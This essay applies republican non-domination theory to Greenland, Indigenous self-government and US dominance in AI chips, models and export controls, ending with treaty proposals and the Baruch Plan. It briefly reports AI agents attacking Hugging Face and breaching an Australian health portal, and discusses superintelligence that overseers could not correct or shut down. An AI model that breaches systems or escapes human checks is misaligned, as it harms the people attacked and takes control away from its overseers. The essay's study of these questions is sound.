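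Young's view takes American interests into account. The United States has a missile-warning base in Greenland, and whoever governs the island affects American security. That gives the United States a claim to negotiate, but not to own the island. A 1951 treaty with Denmark already lets it keep forces there. In 2004 Greenland's own government signed an amendment under which the United States consults both Denmark and Greenland before making significant changes. This is close to the joint regulation Young recommends, though no court could make the United States honour it.

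Denmark has also wronged Greenlanders. In the 1960s and 1970s Danish doctors fitted thousands of Greenlandic women and girls with contraceptive coils, many without their consent, and Denmark apologised for this in 2025. Greenlanders now have far more control, but they still need Denmark's agreement to leave and Danish money to stay solvent. Independence would free them from Danish power but could expose them more to American power. Nielsen said in January 2026 that if Greenland had to choose between the United States and Denmark at that moment, it would choose Denmark. That may be the sensible choice for a people of 57,000, but having to make it under threat is itself a loss of freedom.

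### Who is a people?

In 1953 Denmark moved the Inughuit, a small group in north-western Greenland, from their home at a few days' notice because an American base was expanding. Danish courts later awarded them compensation, but in 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that they weren't a people distinct from other Greenlanders. A claim to self-determination is worth little to a group that isn't recognised as a distinct people, and a court of the larger state usually decides whether it is one.

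According to Neer, Young thinks that peoples become distinct through their dealings with others, and that distinctness is a matter of degree. On this view, a people doesn't have to prove pure descent or an unchanged culture. The Inter-American Court took a similarly broad view of the Saramaka, whose ancestors escaped from slavery and so weren't Suriname's first inhabitants. But a people either has the right to refuse a base or doesn't, so someone has to decide whether the Inughuit have that right or only Greenland as a whole does.

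In *Paradoxes of self-determination and the right to self-government*, Bauböck makes the question less contentious by restricting secession and treating self-government within a federation as the primary right. A mistake about who is a people does less harm if recognition doesn't include a right to take territory out of the state. States could then recognise groups generously and give each the powers it needs to protect itself. For example, the Inughuit might have a veto over their own removal without running their own foreign policy.

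*Politics of Difference and Nationalism* criticizes Young from the other side, arguing that she can't consistently reject nationalism because her support for group autonomy seems to lead to it, especially for Indigenous peoples. She rejected nationalism because she thought it excluded outsiders and oppressed people within the nation. Much of that criticism doesn't apply to an Indigenous movement that accepts shared institutions, even if the movement calls itself nationalist.

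What outsiders can claim also matters. Stilz's *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* questions the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a right to take part in making it, for instance by voting. If every Lennan affected by the Sarrin's forest could vote on it, the Sarrin could lose by about a hundred to one. Young's principle is safer for the Sarrin as long as outsiders get only a hearing and a remedy for real harm.

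### Members whom their own people dominate

Self-government can leave some members worse off. Santa Clara Pueblo, in New Mexico, granted membership to the children of men who married outsiders but not to the children of women who did. When Julia Martinez challenged the rule, the US Supreme Court held in 1978 that federal courts couldn't hear her case. The ruling protected the pueblo from American judges, but it left Martinez with nobody outside the pueblo to appeal to.

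Such rules don't always come from the people itself. Canadian law used to take Indian status away from women who married men without it, but not from men who married women without it. Sandra Lovelace, a Maliseet woman, complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which found against Canada in 1981, and parliament changed the law in 1985. Kuokkanen (2026), in *Indigenous Gender Justice and Self Determination*, links Indigenous self-determination to gender justice and asks which structural injustices stand in its way. Her approach rightly treats women like Lovelace and Martinez as part of the people whose freedom is at stake.

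Young would allow outside intervention here if the peoples who might face it help decide when it is justified. A human rights court with Indigenous judges could do this better than a settler state's courts, which have often used the protection of women as a reason to take control. But it would need the power to rule against a tribal government, and some peoples would not accept that.

### When the larger partner decides

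Kramm worries that shared institutions may confirm the dependence that colonisation created. He would read Young's federalism as a framework for challenging that dependence, for example through a forum on land claims. Yet the larger people usually decides whether such a forum exists. In 2017 Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander representatives asked for a constitutionally guaranteed "Voice" to advise Australia's parliament. The government rejected this as contrary to equal civic rights. A later government put it to a referendum in October 2023, and about 60 per cent of voters voted no, including a majority in every state. Indigenous people make up less than 4 per cent of the population, so their votes alone couldn't have carried it.

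The Voice would have had no power to block anything. If a majority can refuse a small people even a guaranteed right to give advice, equal status in a joint body will be much harder to get. A consensus rule would stop the larger partner from outvoting the smaller, as it stopped the Onondaga, but it can't make the larger partner join the council or stay in it. A small people is safer if it holds something the other side needs, such as title to land that nobody can build on without its consent. The Tsilhqot'in spent more than twenty years in court to win such title.

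## What power over other states does superior AI give?

The Tsilhqot'in are hard to push aside because they hold land that others want to use. American companies hold most of what other countries want in artificial intelligence. Developers train an AI model on thousands of specialised chips and need more to run it for users. A country without its own chips or models must buy or rent them from others.

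A state or coalition is a superior AI power if its lead in AI lets it impose its will on others in several areas at once. The US government openly wants a large lead. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 quotes Donald Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Such dominance could consist only of selling the best products, which doesn't dominate anyone in the republican sense. A republican would ask what the lead allows Washington to do to a country like Lenna, and whether Lenna could stop it.

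### Who has the chips?

The usual measure of AI strength is compute, the total processing power of AI chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the United States at about 75 per cent of the performance in its dataset and China at 15 per cent. The research organisation Epoch AI has since used customs records to work out where chips went, and its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Epoch AI now considers Germany, Japan and France marginal, though they used to be leaders in scientific supercomputing.

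Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). But ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the total, because its companies also rent compute abroad and use smuggled chips. Access to rented compute is less secure than ownership, because the provider can end the rental and its government may be able to order it to.

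### Permission to compute

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups and set how freely each could buy advanced chips. Eighteen close partners could buy almost freely, countries under an American arms embargo could buy hardly any, and the rest faced limits. Poland and Portugal were in the middle group even though both belong to NATO. That May, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts.

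The Poles escaped the limits but gained no control over whether they would return. The American colonists were in the same position after Parliament repealed the stamp tax. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department formally repealed most of the January rule. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), the same document began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, adding them to about 40 countries already covered. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the department can add more countries.

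The new rule is mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

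Suppose a Lennan company owns 2,000 H100s and rents 600 of them to a Chinese game studio. If the studio wants 200 more, the company needs permission from Washington, even though it has paid for the chips, they are in Lenna, and Lenna's parliament has no objection.

Refusing a licence is interference, but much of the time the rule will work by invigilation. Suppliers have to find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns them, and the Lennan company can carry on undisturbed as long as the answers don't displease Washington. The rule may also work by intimidation, since the Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them. A week before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. The timing could reflect intimidation, but Malaysia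 may have wanted this information anyway.

An American official could reply that nobody is entitled to American chips, so refusing to sell them only withholds an offer. That is a fair reply about unsold chips, but a much weaker one about chips the Lennan company already owns, because the rule takes away a use the company paid for. The reply also assumes that Lenna could buy elsewhere, but Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and China wants those chips itself.

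China has responded partly by smuggling chips. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips had entered the country this way by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's compute. Lenna could hardly do the same, since it has much more to lose from American penalties. It could buy chips jointly with its neighbours, which would give them more bargaining power but not another supplier.

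### Models that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a foreign customer within minutes. It can't do this with an open-weight model, because the developer publishes the numbers that make the model work and anyone can run a copy. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap in capability was about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If every American company cut Lenna off, it could switch to open-weight models not much worse than the ones it had lost.

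Lenna would still need chips to run open models, and it would depend on developers continuing to publish new ones. A developer can't take back a model that Lenna has already downloaded, but it can choose not to release the next one. The strongest open models come mostly from Chinese companies, such as Moonshot and Z.ai. The French company Mistral also publishes capable models, but they have generally trailed the Chinese ones.

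According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the November rule removed the US export control on the weights of advanced models. An American company would therefore face one fewer obstacle to letting Lenna run a closed model on Lennan machines, but it could still refuse.

### Access to a weapon that is also a shield

In September 2026 OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) explains that the worry is about models that can find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI initially gave Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities only to testers. According to Fortune (2026), these included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme, which OpenAI declined to name. OpenAI planned to widen access for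 defenders later, and in November it launched GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for vulnerability research (Riley, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, 2026).

These limits make sense because criminals would want the same capabilities. But they mean that a foreign government has a tool that could find weak points in Lenna's power grid, while the engineers who defend the grid need a foreign company's permission to use it. In August OpenAI promised to deploy such models "responsibly and broadly for the benefit of all humanity". The promise may well be sincere, but a kind master could make a similar one. According to Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra modelini duyurdu! Üst düzey güvenlik açıklarını buluyor*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Astra went through a voluntary White House review and that officials asked for no changes to its safeguards. Lenna would have to rely on that review,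 although the officials involved are not accountable to it.

Shutting down another state's power grid would be interference. Cyber capabilities are also well suited to invigilation, because an intruder can stay in a network unnoticed and act only if the government does something unwelcome. In 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some critical infrastructure networks for at least five years. There is no public evidence that the United States has used Astra against another state, but republican theorists are also concerned with what the United States could do with it.

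Weaker states have some ways to resist. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each. Lenna's defenders could use the same model to look for flaws in their own systems, and its government could threaten to retaliate. But many other people could also use the model to attack Lenna. And if the lag stays at six months, the leader will always have better tools by the time Lenna gets today's best ones.

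Evidence about military AI is thinner, partly because armed forces keep their systems secret. Ukraine's experience in March 2025 gives some idea of what dependence on another state could mean. The United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine and suspended Ukrainian access to a service that supplied commercial satellite images. Sharing resumed about a week later, after Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal. An army that relied on a foreign company's AI to choose targets or guide drones could face similar pressure. It could protect itself by using several suppliers or accepting somewhat worse systems that it could run alone.

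### Talking to another country's voters

AI could also give a state or company power over a foreign government by influencing its voters. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In Canada and Poland, the conversations moved opposing voters by about ten percentage points. But the participants had agreed to take part in a study, and voters at home can end the conversation whenever they like. The study shows that chatbots can persuade voters, but it doesn't show that anyone has used them to decide an election.

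Honest persuasion by a foreign machine doesn't dominate voters, but misleading them is interference. Anyone who can edit a popular chatbot's instructions has some power to mislead its users, whatever country they live in. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation. Users noticed this clumsy change at once, but they could easily miss a small bias in answers about Lenna's port tax.

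Lenna could test chatbots before elections, require companies to disclose their chatbots' instructions, or block a service that refused. Blocking a service would disrupt schools and businesses if they had come to rely on it. On present evidence, control over chatbots gives a state less power than control over chips, though that power may grow as more people get their news from chatbots.

### Building on someone else's machines

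The United States also wants other countries to build on its technology. In July 2025 Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program to promote packages of chips, data, models, security and applications. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the program's stated goal is to advance American leadership and reduce dependence on AI from foreign adversaries. The U.S. Department of Commerce wants the next generation of the world's AI infrastructure to be built on American "technology, standards, and values". Companies had submitted 78 applications to the program by July 2026, according to the department's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026).

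A government can turn down one of these packages, so offering one isn't domination. But attractive terms can create dependence, as Hirschman saw with trade. Suppose an American package for Lenna's hospitals costs €100 million a year and a rival's costs €110 million. Lenna takes the American one. Five years later, moving the records and retraining the staff would cost €300 million. Including those costs, switching to the rival would cost €850 million over the next five years, so the American supplier could charge up to €170 million a year before Lenna would save money by leaving. The supplier could also ask for something other than money, such as patients' data.

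The supplier's government can also use this dependence. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court, and the facts remain in dispute. The court later decided to replace its Microsoft software with a German alternative. This was at least intimidation in Pettit's sense, since the court acted on what it thought might happen.

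Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a much more extreme version, in which a few AI companies absorb much of the world economy and merge into the security services of their home states. They could then launch "the equivalent of national strikes" on a country by denying it critical applications. Carvalho considers this unlikely and says the danger depends partly on how hard it is for others to catch up with the leading companies. Open models are only a short time behind the leading ones, which makes this scenario less likely for now.

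Even in today's milder conditions, Lenna depends on both an American company, which can refuse to serve it for business reasons, and the American government, which can forbid the company to serve it. Restraining only the government would leave Lenna dependent on the company's goodwill. Companies also sometimes oppose Washington, and their protests helped to stop the January 2025 rule. In that case, Poland's interests happened to coincide with those of companies that wanted to sell it chips.

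### How much can others hold back?

American AI depends on other countries too. Virtually all advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, according to Lawfare. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and South Korean companies make much of the memory. If these countries together stopped supplying the United States, American AI companies would soon struggle to expand.

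Control of a chokepoint gives Taiwan and the Netherlands a reason to expect protection, but it is less clear that they could safely refuse American demands. Taiwan relies on American weapons and possible American help against China. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has stopped ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China. The United States also claims authority over foreign products that contain American technology. ICLE, a research centre on law and economics, quotes the analyst Gregory Allen's view that this authority may cover all the chip-making equipment "made by any company on Earth".

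China is in a stronger position. It makes roughly half of the world's printed circuit boards, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025) warns that losing that supply would probably shut down American electronics manufacturing in several sectors, including some that supply the armed forces. In October 2025 China announced new controls on rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets, but neither government could dictate terms to the other. Within weeks China agreed to suspend the controls for a year, while the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

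Conditions inside the United States also limit its lead. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing this year, roughly 2 per cent of the country's GDP, but calls the lead "fragile". Electricity grids are short of capacity, permits are hard to get, and political opposition is growing. Gulf states are offering energy and money to attract data centres. Data centres built there would weaken the American lead less if their chips required American licences.

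### A lead that no coalition could offset

The evidence up to December 2026 shows that the United States has a large lead in compute and a short one in models. These leads give it considerable power over states that depend on its chips and software, in some cases enough to dominate them on particular matters. They do not let it impose its will on China, and a coalition that included the main chip-making countries could do it serious damage, so at present it is a superior AI power only in relation to some states.

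Forecasts of a decisive lead usually assume that AI will speed up its own development, so that the same lead in months becomes a larger lead in capability. Suppose one country is always four months ahead of the next. If capability doubles every year, the leader's systems are about 26 per cent more capable. If it doubles every month, they are sixteen times as capable, and the leader might be able to break into its rivals' networks or find a defence against their missiles before they could respond.

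This forecast has several uncertain steps. Followers might speed up too, by copying published models or using last month's AI to do research, although they would need a lot of chips for that. Sixteen times the score on some measure might also bring much less than sixteen times the power. A country with nuclear weapons on submarines could remain very dangerous to attack, however good its enemy's software was.

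*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) distinguishes bounded gaps in capability from radical ones. It discusses an imagined AI that governs people, but the distinction is useful for states too. When the gap is bounded, checks on power work somewhat independently, so one can hold if another fails. When the gap is radical, they tend to fail together, because they all require the weaker side to understand what the stronger is doing. Lenna now has several partial protections, including open models, other suppliers and alliances. A rival that could outthink all of Lenna's diplomats, engineers and generals might get around them all.

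If such a lead is possible, a coalition of the countries that supply chips would have more influence over the leader while it still needed to expand than after it had pulled away. Stopping the supply of new chips would leave the leader with the ones it had already installed, which at present would be most of the world's total. The suppliers might find it hard to act early, since each would be giving up good business and American protection to prevent something that might never happen. By Machiavelli's account, Rome's Italian allies made a similar mistake by rebelling too late.

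## What would make a superior AI power non-dominating?

Rome's Italian allies could have demanded guarantees while Rome still needed their armies. States that depend on American AI could do the same now if they knew what to demand. Some people think these states need very few guarantees as long as the leading power is democratic and generous.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, an AI company, set out a hopeful version of this view in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only temporarily, by securing its chip supply and keeping chips from its adversaries. The lead would give the coalition military superiority. The coalition would also offer the benefits of AI, such as new medicines and faster growth, to more and more countries in exchange for their support for its efforts to promote democracy.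 Eventually even its adversaries would be better off accepting this bargain than continuing to compete. Amodei called the strategy an "entente". Tegmark writes in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that others privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China".

The proposal has much in its favor. If someone is going to gain a decisive lead, people in Lenna would surely prefer a group of democracies to a dictatorship. The members of a coalition can restrain one another, and journalists and courts can expose what their governments do. A shared cancer cure would also save people who can't wait for a fairer world order.

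In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry argues that a leading state can have good reason to restrain itself. After winning a major war, it can dominate other states, abandon them, or bind itself and them through common institutions. Binding itself is often the wisest choice because its advantage won't last. It gives up some immediate gains in return for rules that will still serve it after it declines, and it spends less on coercion. Weaker states accept the rules because they make both domination and abandonment less likely. Ikenberry thinks democracies can make this bargain more credibly because outsiders can see how they reach decisions and can lobby them. His main example is the United States after 1945, which bound itself and its allies through institutions such as NATO and the International Monetary Fund.

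In March 1966 President Charles de Gaulle announced that France was leaving NATO's military command and told American forces to leave the country. They were gone by the following April. Ten years earlier, Soviet tanks had crushed Hungary when it tried to leave the Soviet alliance. A republican would want to know why the Americans left. If they left only because President Lyndon Johnson was reasonable, France had depended on his restraint. But to stay, the United States would have had to occupy an ally in front of all its other allies, which would have been ruinous for any president.

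Ikenberry's leader builds goodwill because it expects to decline. A coalition that expects AI to keep extending its lead has less reason to do so. Under Amodei's bargain, the coalition may also be the only supplier of the new medicines if it has kept chips from its rivals. Lenna could then hardly refuse to support the coalition's strategy, whatever that came to include.

### Kind machines and kind states

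The philosopher Robert Sparrow uses Pettit's theory against a similar hope about machines. Many AI researchers have asked how to make a superintelligent AI friendly, but Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that a friendly one would still make people unfree. He starts from a remark by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who said in 1970 that if people were lucky, the machines might keep them as pets. A kind owner may let a pet roam the house, but only for as long as the owner chooses.

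Sparrow argues that people would be unfree under a friendly AI even if it asked them what they want and merely carried it out. Citizens control a government because they can check it when it fails to convince them, in the last resort by overthrowing it. A superintelligence might listen just as well, but nobody could check it. Sparrow adds that even if the AI were certain never to want to harm anyone, people would still be unfree if it had the power to harm them. Only an AI that was unable to turn on them would leave them free, and he doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence.

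Sparrow's argument about motives applies unchanged to states. A coalition that consulted Lenna every year and took its advice would still be Lenna's master if it could stop listening whenever it liked. But Sparrow assumes an AI that can defeat every attempt to limit it, and no government is like that yet. Governments consist of people who disagree, and they have rivals and foreign suppliers. They can also limit themselves by giving up some of their capabilities, such as by putting chips under another country's control, which doesn't require anyone to fix their motives permanently.

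Sparrow accepts that people might sometimes have reason to become an AI's pets, though he says they should see this as a threat and not a promise. Lenna might likewise have reason to prefer Amodei's coalition to a crueller leader, but would still not be free.

Rost's 2026 paper, which distinguishes bounded from radical gaps in capability, also sets out six tests for giving a superintelligent AI a limited role in government. Rost asks whether its authority would be legitimate, whether people could hold it to account, whether they could correct it or shut it down, whether they could contest its decisions, whether its powers would stay within limits, and whether the system would survive its failure. The AI fails four of them because of the capability gap itself. Rost's main point about domination is that a formal right to override the AI is useless to people who lack the practical ability to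 use it. Legislators have that ability with a central bank, because they understand inflation well enough to judge its work and can change its mandate.

That point also applies to states, as does Rost's account of how a limited authority grows. Lenna's parliament might let the coalition's AI run its customs service, then its hospitals, then the scheduling of its courts, because the AI did each job better. Every vote would be democratic, but Lenna might end up unable to take any of the jobs back.

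Rost's worry that nobody could follow the AI's reasoning applies less to foreign governments, which have human reasons for what they do that Lenna's diplomats can usually work out. This would change if the leading power's officials came to rely on advice whose reasoning they couldn't understand, because Lenna would then be dominated by a power that did not control its own decisions.

### What the weaker states would need

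Pettit, Gädeke and Young developed their theories of international order without a superior AI power in mind, so the following conditions are inferences from their work. Such a power would be non-dominating if:

- it had agreed with weaker states on a list of choices that its AI may not touch, such as how they vote, legislate, judge cases and run their power grids;
- weaker states could make a breach cost it more than it gained;
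- it could cut off their access to chips and models only on grounds fixed in advance, after long notice, and subject to an independent arbitrator;
- they could challenge its actions before a body it didn't control, and that body could halt the actions while it decided;
- they could verify its conduct with their own inspectors and tools;
- it didn't obstruct their alliances or punish them for using rival suppliers;
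- it gave help through organisations in which no single donor could dictate the terms.

The protected choices apply Pettit's idea of sovereign liberties, and the rule about help comes from his worry about depending on a single benefactor. Penalties and alliances matter because they give the AI more to lose by interfering. The right to challenge and halt the AI's actions follows from Gädeke's and Young's view that the weaker party must share in the institutions that judge interference. Verification addresses invigilation, since a promise that no AI is waiting in Lenna's power grid gives Lenna little assurance unless it can inspect the grid.

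The power to halt an action has to work faster than it has in the past. In May 1984, a month after Nicaragua sued, the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to stop laying mines off its ports. A month is quick for a court, but an AI system might disable a power grid in minutes. The most dangerous actions therefore have to be checked beforehand. For example, the leader's AI might need a second government's approval before entering another state's networks. The leader would want an exception for stopping an attack in progress and would be tempted to stretch it.

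Verification takes expertise that a small state may not have. Suppose an institute able to examine frontier AI costs €210 million a year. Lenna has a national income of €50 billion a year, so it would spend 0.42 per cent of that income if it funded the institute alone. If it shared the cost equally with its six small neighbours, each state would pay €30 million. They would still need the leader to let the institute's staff in.

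Rost rejects an arrangement if it fails any one test. That seems too strict for relations between states, because some of these protections can replace others. If Lenna can switch to another supplier within a month, it can accept a weak arbitrator. But it can hardly do without verification, which it needs to know whether it has anything to complain about, or the means to impose penalties, without which its complaints won't change anything.

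The list omits control of the leading power by its own citizens because they may use that control only to protect themselves. American voters might vote out a president who turned AI against them but re-elect one who used it to get cheap minerals from Lenna. Similarly, Parliament's accountability to voters in Britain did not make the American colonists of the 1760s any freer. Citizens' control does help outsiders a little, since a free press may reveal a breach and an opposition party may object to it.

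### Promises, permits, partnerships and treaties

The simplest posture the leading power could adopt towards weaker states is to promise restraint. After Donald Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. (The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.) A promise gives other states something to appeal to, and the leading power may lose some esteem if it breaks it. But a promise alone meets none of the conditions, though it may help settle which choices are off limits.

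The leader could instead share its technology but keep the right to stop, as the United States does with chip licences. Such sharing can be worth little, as Britain learned in 1946. In 1943 it had joined its atomic research to the American bomb project under the secret Quebec Agreement, which also barred either country from using the bomb against others without the other's consent. In August 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most sharing of atomic secrets, even with Britain. Most members didn't know that the agreement existed. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952, but Lenna couldn't train a rival system if it lost access to American AI.

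Joint control of computing or models would be safer, though much depends on who physically holds them. Uranium enrichment is a useful comparison. In the 1970s Iran acquired an indirect 10 per cent stake in Eurodif, an enrichment plant in France. It cancelled its order after the 1979 revolution, and when it later wanted uranium, France refused to deliver any, although Iran still had its shares. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up Urenco under a 1970 treaty. It has plants in all three countries and the three governments supervise it jointly, so none of them could cut the others off as easily as France cut off Iran.

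If Lenna and its neighbours owned a data centre together with the leading power, they would want it on their own soil, with engineers who could run it without the leader's help. This would secure their access, but it would do very little to restrain a leader that had twenty similar data centres at home.

A verified treaty can limit what the leader does with its own machines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the full text of one. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban the most dangerous research. Inspectors would track chips and check how they are used. The treaty is meant to prevent a catastrophe, but it would also keep any signatory from pulling far ahead of the others.

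The treaty's weakness for Lenna is that great powers would lead it. Two great powers that inspected each other could stop fearing each other and still do as they liked with everyone else. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is somewhat like this. International inspectors check that most members aren't making bombs, while five members may keep theirs and have never had to accept the same inspections. Of the four postures, a verified treaty could meet the most conditions, but only if weaker states had inspectors and votes of their own. It would also need separate terms on access and aid, because a limit on training doesn't oblige anyone to supply Lenna with chips.

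### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States had the kind of lead that people now imagine for AI. It owned the world's only atomic bombs, about nine by the middle of the year. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States at the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with uranium mines. The authority's inspectors would have wide access, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

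The proposed end state would have satisfied several of the conditions well. No country would have had the bomb, all would have shared in the authority, and not even the United States could have vetoed a penalty against itself.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed pursuing the same goal in the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within months, then work out controls. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its mines and give up its own bomb project while the Americans still had their bombs. The Soviet Union also expected to lose most votes. On 30 December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

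The Soviet objection was reasonable by republican standards, even though Stalin would probably have refused any plan that opened his country to inspectors. During the transition, the weaker side would have given up its means of protection and relied on the stronger side to keep its word. The Soviet alternative had the opposite fault, because the Americans would have given up their bombs with no way to check that nobody else was building any.

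A State Department report on which Baruch drew had a better idea for the long run, which was to spread the authority's plants across many countries. A state that seized the plants on its own territory would then soon face others with plants of their own. The plan allowed for the possibility that the treaty might one day break down, and was meant to ensure that whoever broke it gained little.

The order of steps matters even more with AI because AI, unlike the American bomb, may help to design its successors. A leader could therefore be much further ahead at the end of a long negotiation than at the start.

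### The proposals of 2026

On 28 July 2026, staff from the major AI developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, over 1,300 employees called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" the automation of AI research through international coordination. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that technical verification tools could let the two countries slow down together without having to trust each other.

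Amodei took up the phrase in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that an attack on the company Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents had shown what uncontrolled systems might do. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each AI company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thinks this could gain time without giving up the American lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also backs restricting the chips and chip-making equipment China can buy.

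Amodei is more cautious now than he was in 2024, but mainly about the AI systems themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and wants to maintain export controls. He proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. He also reports that evaluators have started work at Anthropic. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic describes a scenario in which democracies have a "commanding lead", and says the chance to lock in that lead may not last.

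The evaluators are the most useful part for weaker states, though Amodei didn't design them for that purpose. They could find out whether a company is building tools to attack Lenna's power grid. At present they would have no duty to tell Lenna, but that would be fairly easy to change. In the euro area, the teams that supervise large banks include officials from several countries, and weaker states could similarly appoint some of the evaluators.

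Slowing down would help Lenna indirectly, by giving it time to organise with its neighbours before the gap grew. But Amodei's proposals don't limit what the United States may do with its lead, and the export controls restrict who else can become a supplier. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". The newspaper is not a neutral critic, but its complaint about rival suppliers is fair. A Chinese lead would raise the same problem for Lenna, with less chance of hearing about abuses.

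Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, recommend developing verification and extending the American lead over China, partly to increase American leverage in negotiations. That leverage might produce a better treaty, as Baruch presumably hoped when he negotiated during the American nuclear monopoly. But a larger lead would also increase American leverage over every other country in the meantime, and there might never be a treaty.

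The US and Chinese governments have agreed on much less. After a summit in late September, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to both governments' statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected notification of incidents but no comprehensive governance. The same article mentions that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian government health portal. The US-China channel gives Australia no right to be told about similar breaches.

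November's understanding about human control of military AI didn't slow the competition either. Four days before Bessent described it, the US Commerce Department issued its new limits on renting American chips to Chinese companies. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump has rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, quotes him saying "whoever wins AI wins".

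Kumari also asks whether the rest of the world can have a say if two powers set the pace. So far it has had very little. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) suggests that middle powers should pool their resources and that voluntary pledges should lead to binding rules, with an international body to enforce them. Of the 2026 proposals, this one comes closest to what weaker states need. They could begin pooling without waiting for either great power, but they couldn't enforce binding rules on both without substantial help from at least one.

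### Could the leader take it all back?

A state strong enough to dominate others may be strong enough to break any agreement not to. Ikenberry's favourite example gives this objection some support. Under the Bretton Woods monetary system, the United States had promised to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold. Keeping the promise became expensive, and on 15 August 1971 President Richard Nixon announced, without first consulting those governments, that the United States would stop. The other governments had to adapt.

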